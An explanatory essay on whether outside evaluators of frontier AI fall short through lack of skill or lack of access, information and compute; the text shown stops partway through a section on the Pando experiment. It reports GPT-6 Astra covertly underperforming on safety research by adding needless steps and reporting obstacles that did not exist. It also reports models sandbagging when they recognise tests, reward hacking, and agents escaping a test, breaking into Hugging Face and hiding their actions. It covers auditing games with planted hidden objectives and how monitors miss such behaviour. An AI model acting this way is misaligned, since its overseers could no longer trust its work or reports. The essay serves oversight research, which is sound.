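# Whether outside evaluators of frontier AI lack skill, or lack information, access and compute

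## What is claimed about outside evaluators, and how would a lack of skill differ from a lack of access?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general AI models of their time. A few companies train them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These developers have their own staff test the models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and sometimes bring in outside evaluators too. Outside evaluators are people or organizations that test a model, or review its developer's safety claims, without working for the developer. One example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes that do similar work.

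Many people think outside evaluators are less competent than company staff, and they may be right. But company staff also know how their employer trained the model, can use versions of it that nobody else sees, and have a lot of computing power. An outsider who finds less than an insider may be less skilled, or may have had less information, access or computing power. Better training and hiring would help with a lack of skill but do little about the other shortages.

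### What an evaluator does

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, said in *METR Updates & Research Directions* (2024) that METR wants evaluations to give a number that rises as models become more dangerous, and whose absolute value shows when a developer needs to put protections in place.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes its members' practices. The members are frontier developers, and the report divides the work of outside assessors roughly into three kinds. Some assessors check the developer's own work, by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning from test results to a release decision. Some run their own tests or attack the safeguards as a criminal might. Others supply knowledge the developer lacks, such as virology.

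Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Asking the model directly is not much use, because it will probably refuse. It learned to refuse in post-training, when the developer turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant or agent. Developers can also train a helpful-only model, a version that follows requests and hasn't learned to refuse dangerous ones. They keep checkpoints too, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and these let a tester see when a behaviour first appeared.

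Even when a model does not refuse a task, its first attempt seldom shows the most it can do. Elicitation is the work of drawing out that full ability. The tester can reword the prompts or build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. They can also use more inference compute (the computing power used to run a model rather than train it) or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen task or set of examples.

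Insiders get elicitation wrong too. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 post on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards), quotes the company's report on its Claude 3 model. Anthropic's testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model. They also judged their method of removing refusals to be worse than training a helpful-only model from scratch, and thought it might have damaged the abilities they were trying to measure. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that the model was far enough below the danger thresholds for this not to matter much. That may well be so, but staff with full access to a model can still fall well short of what a better test would find.

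How much a tester can see also varies. With black-box access, they see only the model's outputs. With white-box access, they can inspect and modify its weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity. Grey-box access gives them some of the internals or some extra information about the model. Anyone can download, run and fine-tune an open-weight model, so outsiders have white-box access without asking the developer, though the weights do not come with a record of how they were produced.

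Testers may not be able to see a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before its answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes discussed OpenAI's o1, which kept this text hidden from users. She said such a model might recognise one of METR's published tests and do a mediocre job on purpose. She did not think this likely, but she worried that the test result would be the same for a weak model and for a dangerous one that was holding back. A model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves, is called evaluation awareness. Even a very skilled evaluator cannot settle the question without the reasoning text, while a less skilled one who can read it has at least a chance, provided that the written reasoning reflects the real reasoning, which Barnes did not take for granted either.

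### Who says that outsiders lack expertise

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo on how governments should divide up the work, Thurnherr, Trager and thirteen colleagues write that the private sector holds "much of the expertise and data" needed to develop evaluations. The phrase covers both the expertise of individual people and the data that companies own. It also applies not only to developers but to the rest of the private sector, including the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, and one of the memo's concerns is that specialists prefer private firms to government. When they compare four ways to organise the work, Thurnherr and colleagues credit developers specifically with high expertise and good value for money, but count their conflict of interest against them.

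The memo by Thurnherr and colleagues treats skill and access as separate criteria for deciding who should do what. Testing whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon takes rare skills, extensive access to the model and perhaps classified information. Few people are proficient in designing human-uplift studies for biological risk, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, but the design needs no special access. Black-box tests of a model's use in cyberattacks need only moderately rare skills and no special access. An outsider could therefore fail at the uplift study purely through lack of skill, and more access would not help, while even an excellent outsider could fail at the biological weapon test through lack of access. Thurnherr and colleagues add that public and private bodies can build expertise over time if they have the resources, which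 suggests that a shortage of skill may be less permanent. These claims are considered judgements, and they did not measure how well any evaluator performs.

The Frontier Model Forum claimed in a 2025 report that few outside organisations can carry out "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose assessments". This is only partly a claim about competence. Rigour depends partly on skill, but security concerns whether outsiders can keep a developer's secrets, which has no bearing on whether they can find a flaw. The Forum also makes a narrower claim about skill, that people who combine rigorous elicitation with deep knowledge of a risk area remain scarce. They are presumably scarce inside the companies as well. In the same report, the Forum names specialised domain knowledge as what developers most often borrow from outsiders.

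Elsewhere the Forum credits internal teams with "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", and recommends giving outsiders only the minimum information necessary. It also grants that repeating a developer's test may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are often hard to arrange. Together, these passages suggest that insiders know more largely because of where they work, and that their employers decide how much of that knowledge to share. The claim that competent outsiders are few may still be true, but the Forum represents these companies, and they stand to gain from the claim because it weakens the case for requiring them to submit to outside evaluation.

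### The exchange of 2024

The dispute became public in the autumn of 2024. In September Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, a personal list of what the company would have to get right. One item concerned safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe in given circumstances. Bowman (2024) wrote that the most urgent safety problem Anthropic could not directly address was the need for widely respected outside organisations that could judge these cases "competently". He thought the company could do little to help create such organisations, because they must have no conflict of interest with the firms they judge. A commenter on the forum copy of *The Checklist* strongly agreed about the need but disagreed that Anthropic could do so little.

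A month later Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The LessWrong post quoted above criticised the revision for leaving the main decisions to the chief executive and one other officer, and argued that a more ambitious policy would involve strong outside auditing. An Anthropic employee addressed as Zac replied that he knew of no third party able to perform such an audit. He pointed out that METR disclaimed the role, and called third-party auditing "a fabricated option" for now, though Anthropic was funding new evaluators.

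In its 2024 post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to regard it as having audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Its reasons were that confidentiality agreements had covered all the work, that there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release, and that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. For GPT-4 it quoted OpenAI's account that the testers, from the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both. Zac used METR's statement as evidence of what outsiders were able to do, though it describes what METR had been given. His reading has some support, because METR also said that whether it expanded into this work would depend partly on its success in hiring the right talent and on the kind of expertise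 that good elicitation takes.

The critic made much the same point about access in reply to Zac, and in a sidenote credited Bowman with seeing the need for competent third parties. Beth Barnes of METR then answered Zac. Her forum profile, which lists the comment, says her views are her own, and she wrote "we" when describing METR's capacity and "I" when giving her opinion of the developers. She admitted that METR was "somewhat capacity constrained" and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for all the leading companies. But she thought the companies' willingness to share access and information was "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise". She added that it would be misleading to conclude that Anthropic was eager for outside oversight and simply could not find anybody useful.

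Barnes said that her ranking held especially for jobs that take METR little labour, such as commenting on a draft policy, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe. An outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's is called an embedded evaluator. The admitted shortage of capacity matters more for a full evaluation of a new model on short notice, which is nearer to what Zac had in mind. Capacity is not quite the same as expertise, because a team of excellent testers can still be too small for the work.

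METR also has an interest in the answer. It had already said it wanted to do third-party evaluations and might hire and raise money for them, and developers had given it computing credits. Wider access would make its work easier and strengthen its position. Barnes sold her shares in OpenAI, where she once worked, to limit conflicts of interest, but the sale does not remove this one. Zac's answer suited Anthropic just as well. Neither of them offered a measurement, so the exchange mostly shows that informed people inside and outside the developers disagreed.

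### Telling skill from inputs

One workable way to distinguish an evaluator's skills from their inputs is to ask what they would take to a new employer. They would keep their skill in designing tests, eliciting behaviour and reading results, but lose their inputs, which are information, model access, tools, compute and time.

Barnes's own career illustrates the difference between skill and access. At OpenAI, she examined code-writing models for misalignment before their release, according to METR's staff profile *Beth Barnes*. When she left, she kept whatever she had learned about doing this, but not her access to the unreleased models.

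The test is harder to apply to what people remember. Bowman observes in *The Checklist* that a company's key research findings often fit into a few sentences or paragraphs, and that departing staff will naturally remember them. It still seems best to count such knowledge as an input, because confidentiality agreements stop former staff from using it openly, and because knowledge of how a developer trained one model becomes outdated when the next one arrives. A feel for how frontier models behave counts as skill, because people keep it when they leave, but they may have developed it through years of daily access. If so, outsiders lack some skill today because they lacked access a few years ago, and a comparison of people as they are now would attribute that gap entirely to skill.

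This example is invented, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. A model has 100 known flaws, and four teams look for them. Two teams are insiders and two are outsiders. One team of each kind gets the information, access and compute that developers' staff have, and the other does not.

| Flaws found, out of 100 (invented) | With the inputs | Without the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 80 | 45 |
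| Outsiders | 65 | 40 |

In practice, we see only insiders with the inputs, who score 80, and outsiders without them, who score 40. The other two cells show how much of this 40-point gap comes from skill and how much from access. Outsiders with the inputs score 65, so access alone accounts for 25 points. Insiders without the inputs score 45, so skill alone accounts for 5. The remaining 10 points appear only when skill and inputs are both present. For example, an insider may know how to use a checkpoint that an outsider would leave unused, but can't apply that knowledge without the checkpoint.

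Those 10 points can't be assigned to skill or inputs alone. If one adds the inputs first, they account for 25 of the 40 points, or 62.5%. If one adds the skill first, the inputs raise the score from 45 to 80, which is 35 of the 40 points, or 87.5%. Both figures are correct. One could average them and say 75%, but that is only a convention. The number of points left over also depends on whether one expects the effects of skill and inputs to add or multiply. If they multiply, the predicted score for insiders with the inputs is about 73, which leaves only about 7 points to explain.

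The choice of order matters less for a practical decision, because the decision starts from the evaluators' current skill and access. In the example, an access mandate (a legal duty on developers to give evaluators specified access or information) raises the outsiders from 40 to 65. Hiring insiders away from developers, with no change in access, raises them to 45. Doing both raises them to 80, so hiring adds 15 points with the mandate and 5 without it.

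Real data for the four cells would have to come from different sources. Data on outsiders without inputs are the easiest to get, since anyone who tests a released model in the ordinary way is in that position. Data on outsiders with inputs require embedded evaluators, or an experiment that gives comparable teams different access to the same model. Comparing the two outsider cells gives the 25-point difference. Adding a developer's own results, if it publishes them, gives the remaining 15-point gap between outsiders with full access and insiders, but doesn't show how much of that gap is skill that would be useful anywhere and how much depends on the inputs.

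Splitting the 15 requires testing insiders without inputs. This is the hardest cell to fill because staff cannot unlearn what they know about their own model, so they would have to test another company's model with only public access. All the teams would need the same hours, and the experimenters should assign the inputs at random, with enough teams in each cell that one brilliant tester does not determine the result. They would also have to plant the flaws themselves, since nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real model, and count false alarms as well as finds. Without such an experiment, former employees who now test other developers' models are the closest match to the missing cell, though the people who leave a developer are hardly a random sample of its staff.

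## What do developers' own testers have that outsiders usually lack?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an outsider might receive into access to the model, information about it, and time. Lacking any one of these tends to cause its own kind of mistake. Skill can make up for some of these gaps, but not all.

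### How the developer trained the model

Test questions sometimes appear in a model's training data, and a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is. Suppose an outsider asks 200 virology questions and the model gets 180 right, or 90%. If the model had memorised the answers to 100 of them from its training data, it got 80 of the other 100 right, so 80% is a better estimate of how it would do on new questions. The outsider could write fresh questions, which takes expertise and time, but still couldn't be sure that the training data held nothing very similar.

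Gaps in the training data can mislead an evaluator too. If the developer left out papers on dangerous pathogens, the model may do badly on a test but do well for a user who pastes those papers into the prompt. Charnock and colleagues think even a list of excluded topics would help evaluators guess what a model has learned. But of the levels of disclosure they describe, only the fullest would let an evaluator check whether the data contains a particular question, through controlled searches. They found no sign that any frontier developer had gone beyond the lowest level.

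Knowledge of post-training matters most for tests of behaviour. Evaluators often use honeypots, tests that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. If the developer trained the model on very similar scenarios, good behaviour in a honeypot may show only that the model has learned what graders want there. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, raised this worry about OpenAI in informal comments, speculating that training on one narrow set of such scenarios might be enough to teach a capable model to spot honeypots. Outsiders can't check this unless they know which scenarios OpenAI used.

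The developer may also have trained the chain of thought to look good. If it penalised the model whenever the written reasoning mentioned cheating, the model might have stopped cheating, or kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. An outsider who reads 1,000 clean transcripts without knowing about the penalty will be too confident that the model is honest, while an insider who knows about it will pay more attention to what the model did.

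Checkpoints can show whether later training has hidden a behaviour. In the same comments, Schoen attributed the better behaviour of finished Claude models to their safety training. He pointed to Anthropic research on an earlier checkpoint without this training, which was free to reward hack (get high marks by exploiting flaws in the scoring). The checkpoint reasoned in the convoluted ways familiar from other models, and increasingly so as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude that the problem had never arisen, and not ask whether further training could bring it back. Skill is little help here, because no prompt can turn a finished model back into its earlier checkpoint.

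### Refusals and hidden reasoning

Without a helpful-only model, an evaluator can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 questions about making a toxin and answers the other 5 correctly, while its helpful-only version would get 70 right. A reported score of 5% would badly understate the danger if somebody later found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals. A skilled outsider can partly make up for this by searching for jailbreaks, but if the search fails, they don't know whether the model can't answer or won't. Testers also need a way to switch off safety classifiers, the separate filters developers use to block dangerous prompts and answers.

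The raw chain of thought helps explain failures that aren't open refusals. If a coding agent abandons a task, its reasoning may show that it misunderstood the instructions or decided not to try. An outsider who sees only the unfinished code may mistake either for a lack of ability.

A recent case at OpenAI suggests that reading the chain of thought is not always enough. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's alignment researchers in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. They noticed GPT-6 Astra doing oddly poor work on safety tasks. It added unnecessary steps, dropped solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitoring software did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

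The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented as either safety research or capabilities work. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on those presented as capabilities work. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly.

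Anyone who could prompt Astra could have run that comparison. Outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Redwood Research, had already been looking for AI sabotage of safety research. The staff's advantage was that they used the model daily on real safety projects, where they could see good solutions being thrown away. An outsider with a fixed set of tests and a few days could easily have missed this.

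### Tools, transcripts and time

Charnock and colleagues point out that a scaffold can greatly change how well the same model performs. If an outsider's scaffold has no way of saving notes, a model may lose track of a long task that it would finish in the developer's scaffold. The outsider would then report that the model can't do long tasks. Skill matters here because good engineers can build a better scaffold, but they may have only days to reproduce what the developer's staff have refined for months.

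Some transcripts are also far too long for people to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A random sample of 100 actions would have less than a 1% chance of including any given one, such as an agent hiding what it had done. An investigator therefore needs the complete logs and software to search them, usually another AI model.

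The search software can also make mistakes. Researchers from METR and Redwood investigated the incident at OpenAI using models similar to the ones that had carried out the attack, and the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the models doing the analysis. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous", as The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A less skilled evaluator using the same models might have believed their analysis.

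Company testers can have more time than outsiders because they can start on checkpoints while training is still going on. Charnock and colleagues report that outsiders had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, they say, evaluators can use existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. If a tester discovers on the last day that a broken tool caused half of the model's failures, the report will probably understate what the model can do. But if outsiders get longer, the developer may keep changing the model during that time, so the version they test may differ from the one it releases.

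### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Even a limited view of a model's internals can make rare behavior much easier to measure. Suppose a model would agree to a dangerous request one time in 1,000. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals, yet a million such requests from users would produce about 1,000 agreements. If the developer reveals the probabilities the model gives each possible next word, the tester may be able to estimate the rate without waiting for the rare answer. Charnock and colleagues class this kind of access as grey-box.

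Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI auditing institute AVERI, argues that outsiders now need much more than this because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. With black-box access alone, the most reassuring results could come from deceptive models that detect this and behave well until their release. Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box test result.

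Its best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often o3 took covert actions, which are deceptive steps such as withholding relevant information. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), one from each organisation, say in their post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

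Those experiments required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't include. They didn't require access to its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, so a developer could let outsiders repeat the o3 experiment while keeping the model's internals private.

The argument for access to activations is that they can reveal a model's awareness of being tested when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. Anthropic looked for this awareness in its model Claude Mythos Preview, using probes (small classifiers that detect a concept in the activations) and a tool that turns activations into words. It found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness. Using a different tool, it found signs of awareness 16% of the time where the model had never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal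 signals connected with awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

These results make it hard to treat a clean transcript as proof that a model didn't recognise a test, but they don't show that every black-box result is badly wrong. A 6.5% detection rate doesn't measure how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, and nobody has an independent record of when a model recognised a test to check the probes against.

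The tools also miss some traits. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026), a research newsletter, describes work on activation oracles, which are models trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. If a trait is present throughout an oracle's training data, the oracle learns to treat it as background and doesn't report it. Oracles are more reliable when a specific round of fine-tuning introduced the trait, because they can compare the model with an earlier version that lacks it. They are worse at finding traits that emerge in the first stage of training or spread across post-training. Apollo describes evaluation awareness as a by-product of general reasoning abilities that develop during training, which sounds closer to the traits oracles are worse at finding. If so, an outsider who gets activations but no checkpoints or training history may learn much less from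 them than an insider would.

Some outsiders would probably know how to use white-box access. Charnock and colleagues cite work on open-weight models in which white-box methods uncovered harmful behaviour and hidden abilities, and anyone can practise on those models. Apollo's researchers had also helped to run the o3 experiment. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and Apollo's examples of activation work on closed models all come from Anthropic's own staff. So there is decent evidence that some outsiders have the skill, but very little about how well it carries over to the largest closed models.

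Apollo's proposals would reduce the skill outsiders need. If a developer can make its model less aware of being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to get an equivalent method that they could switch on without building it themselves. They would still have to judge whether it worked. More broadly, Apollo asks that outsiders get the same kinds of access that the developer's own evaluations relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this as an evaluator, but it still seems a reasonable default, since a developer that used a method in its own tests evidently thought it useful.

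### Questions that need training records

Some questions about a model can't be answered by testing the finished version, however good the access to it. In July 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which sets out what investigators should ask after an AI agent misbehaves. According to The Decoder, METR separates the scope and character of the misbehaviour from its root cause.

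To establish the scope, investigators would ask which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They can answer many of these questions from complete transcripts. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which they can study by running the same models in similar situations if the developer still has the models and allows it.

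Outsiders usually lack the training information needed to find the root cause of a behaviour. METR wants to know whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause. Suppose an agent breaks into a server to steal the answers to a test, and an outsider who reruns it finds that it does this in 5% of attempts. The outsider couldn't tell from that figure whether training had rewarded similar thefts hundreds of times or had never included one. The developer might then fix the test environment but leave in place the training that taught the agent to steal.

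METR therefore asks for permission to interview staff and to run AI classifiers over the training data, which could count how often similar incidents occurred during training. For a deeper investigation, it suggests ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. Ablations give better evidence than a count of whether the incidents affected the model's behavior. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

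The investigation at OpenAI was much smaller. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused mostly on the week from 7 to 13 July (introduction reposted by beSpacific, 2026). The investigation did not cover earlier incidents from training. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms. More skilled investigators might have learned more about that week, but they could not have traced the behaviour back through training without the earlier incidents.

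### What outsiders get in practice

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL). Each includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, control of safety filters | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, output probabilities, filter responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom training objective, direct access to filters |
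| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, summary of internal tests, details of safeguards | Tool settings and detailed test methods | Contents of datasets, scaffold design, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 includes several of the inputs that outsiders most often lack. Charnock and colleagues call it the minimum appropriate under the EU Code, but the outsiders who had a week or less with the two Claude models had far less time than it provides. Developers have sometimes granted parts of AL2, including fine-tuning and output probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, with details of how they worked. Charnock and colleagues know of no outsider who had more than 20 business days, but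 they relied on public information, so some private arrangements may have been better.

They think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers now. But they acknowledge that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, that a dishonest evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time. They argue that confidentiality agreements, controlled interfaces and practices from other industries can deal with most of these problems.

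The usefulness of each kind of access also depends on the others. Detailed information is of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read it. Some flaws are very hard to find with black-box access, even if the evaluator has the full training dataset.

Published records show that developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 for everyone else. The same few outside evaluators work with several developers, and some get funding from the developers they help to evaluate. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. They also count evaluations, so they are a poor measure of how deep each one went or how much access the evaluator had.

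Outside evaluators had little access to models in 2024 but have since gained more. That year, a survey by AI Lab Watch found only one recent public case of a developer sharing a model with an outside evaluator before release. In that case, Google DeepMind shared Gemini models that already had their safety training and did not let the evaluators fine-tune them. By May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive private information for a report on the risks of AI agents inside the companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

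That kind of access is still unusual. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) found in September that most third-party evaluations had not included access to developers' live internal systems. Anthropic has since promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). METR did not get this access for its review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, which it had agreed to do before the announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

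## What happens when auditors get different access to the same model?

To measure how much access matters, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know about it to look for problems. They call this an auditing game. The organisers give auditors different access and, because they know what the flaw is, can compare how often each group finds it.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

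In the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to reward hack and then to keep this aim secret. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective.

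In the usual account of the experiment, three teams had the model's weights and training data and succeeded, while a fourth had neither and failed. If that is right, the result fits the idea that outsiders lack information, access and compute more than they lack skill. But four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, it would be the team without access a quarter of the time.

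Nobody had matched the teams for skill either, so the fourth team may have been weaker. Swapping the teams' access and running the game again would test this, but not with teams that have already learned the answer. Anthropic's July 2025 follow-up, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, acknowledges that auditors vary in skill and calls it "near-impossible" to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results.

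Even if access explains the whole difference in results, a comparison of only four teams can't show which kind of access mattered. A team given both the weights and the training data may need only one of them. If the training data is enough, a developer could let outsiders search it through a controlled tool without sharing the weights.

The methods available in such a game need different kinds of access. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise, such as a feature for medical advice, and it needs access to activations. A search of the training data needs the data but not the weights. Marks and colleagues also introduced persona sampling, in which the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that this may bring out knowledge the model has learned to hide when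 it answers as an assistant. Persona sampling needs neither weights nor data, but it needs more control over the model than an ordinary chat window gives. So an auditor without the weights would have had some promising methods to try, but we can't tell from the game how often they would have succeeded.

### Running the game again with AI agents

Anthropic repeated the game with AI agents in place of the human teams. Every copy of an agent starts with the same ability and no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can change its tools and measure how its success rate changes. Anthropic's agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, which are used to study a model's internal activity. It found the hidden objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both "key to winning".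 In one investigation, the agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

This suggests that weights and data both mattered in the original game. However, Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so 13% may be too high. The agent also sometimes lost track during long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, and the tools that help an agent may not be those that help a person most.

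The way Anthropic organised the work also made a large difference. A single agent tended to fixate on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%, with no new kind of access to the model. Some of that gain comes from extra compute. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time. But designing a process that can pick out the one right answer from ten reports takes skill.

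Auditors can also discover a lot through conversation alone if they do enough of it. Another Anthropic agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Tools that need a good user

A single hidden objective can't show whether a tool is useful in general, so for AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, making up citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each was also trained not to admit its behaviour when asked. Four models share each behaviour, but each of the four was trained differently, because the training method affects how hard a behaviour is to find.

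The auditor was always the same agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and an AI judge counted it as a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times in each condition, for 896 investigations per condition.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
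|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a scaffold | 51.6% |
| Persona sampling with a scaffold | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a scaffold | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. With text completion, the auditor gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Neither method helped the agent when it had to use the method by itself. In two thirds of the investigations where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues also saw agents use a helpful tool only five or ten times before returning to ordinary conversation.

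The scaffold solved this problem by having another AI model write many varied prompts, then running them all and returning the results. That raised the success rate by 16 to 23 points over chat alone. Much of this gain depends on skill in building the scaffold, but the builder would still need permission to use the sampling methods, which ordinary chat doesn't offer. Like the 10 leftover points in the invented example of four teams, the gain appeared only with both skill and access.

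White-box tools gave smaller gains, and only on some of the models. On the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models trained more effectively against confessing, they lowered the success rate by an average of 3 to 4 points. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than about 2 points.

Some tools misled the agent. Honesty steering shifts a model's internal activity toward the patterns that accompany honest answers. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Petri's reports had a more mixed effect. With them, the agent identified models that defer to users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 with chat alone. But its success with models that care strongly about animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Agents that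 read Petri's summaries tested the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their tests to follow up ideas from the summaries.

Some results differ sharply from the averages. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and regulation that gave the agent a subject to ask about. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, neither of which needs access to the model's internals.

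Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behavior. With scaffolded persona sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. When the model wrote messages as a user, it often claimed to be from Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

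Sometimes the agent had good evidence but didn't understand what it meant. One model had learned to hard-code the answers to programming tests it couldn't otherwise pass. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more skilled auditor might well have followed up on those features. Sheshadri and colleagues think that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents improve.

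So AuditBench is fairly good evidence that white-box access adds little for an auditor who doesn't know how to use it, but much weaker evidence about what an expert could do with the same access. It also can't test the other half of the original bundle, access to the training data, because none of its tools let the agent search that data.

### When a look inside adds information

A gain from white-box tools can be misleading if the auditor hasn't asked the model good questions. If an auditor finds a flaw by reading activations, but a few better questions would also have revealed it, the auditor could have found it with more skill instead of more access.

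In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, price and other details. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some had no training in explaining it, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some conditions, it also got the output of a white-box tool for the same ten decisions.

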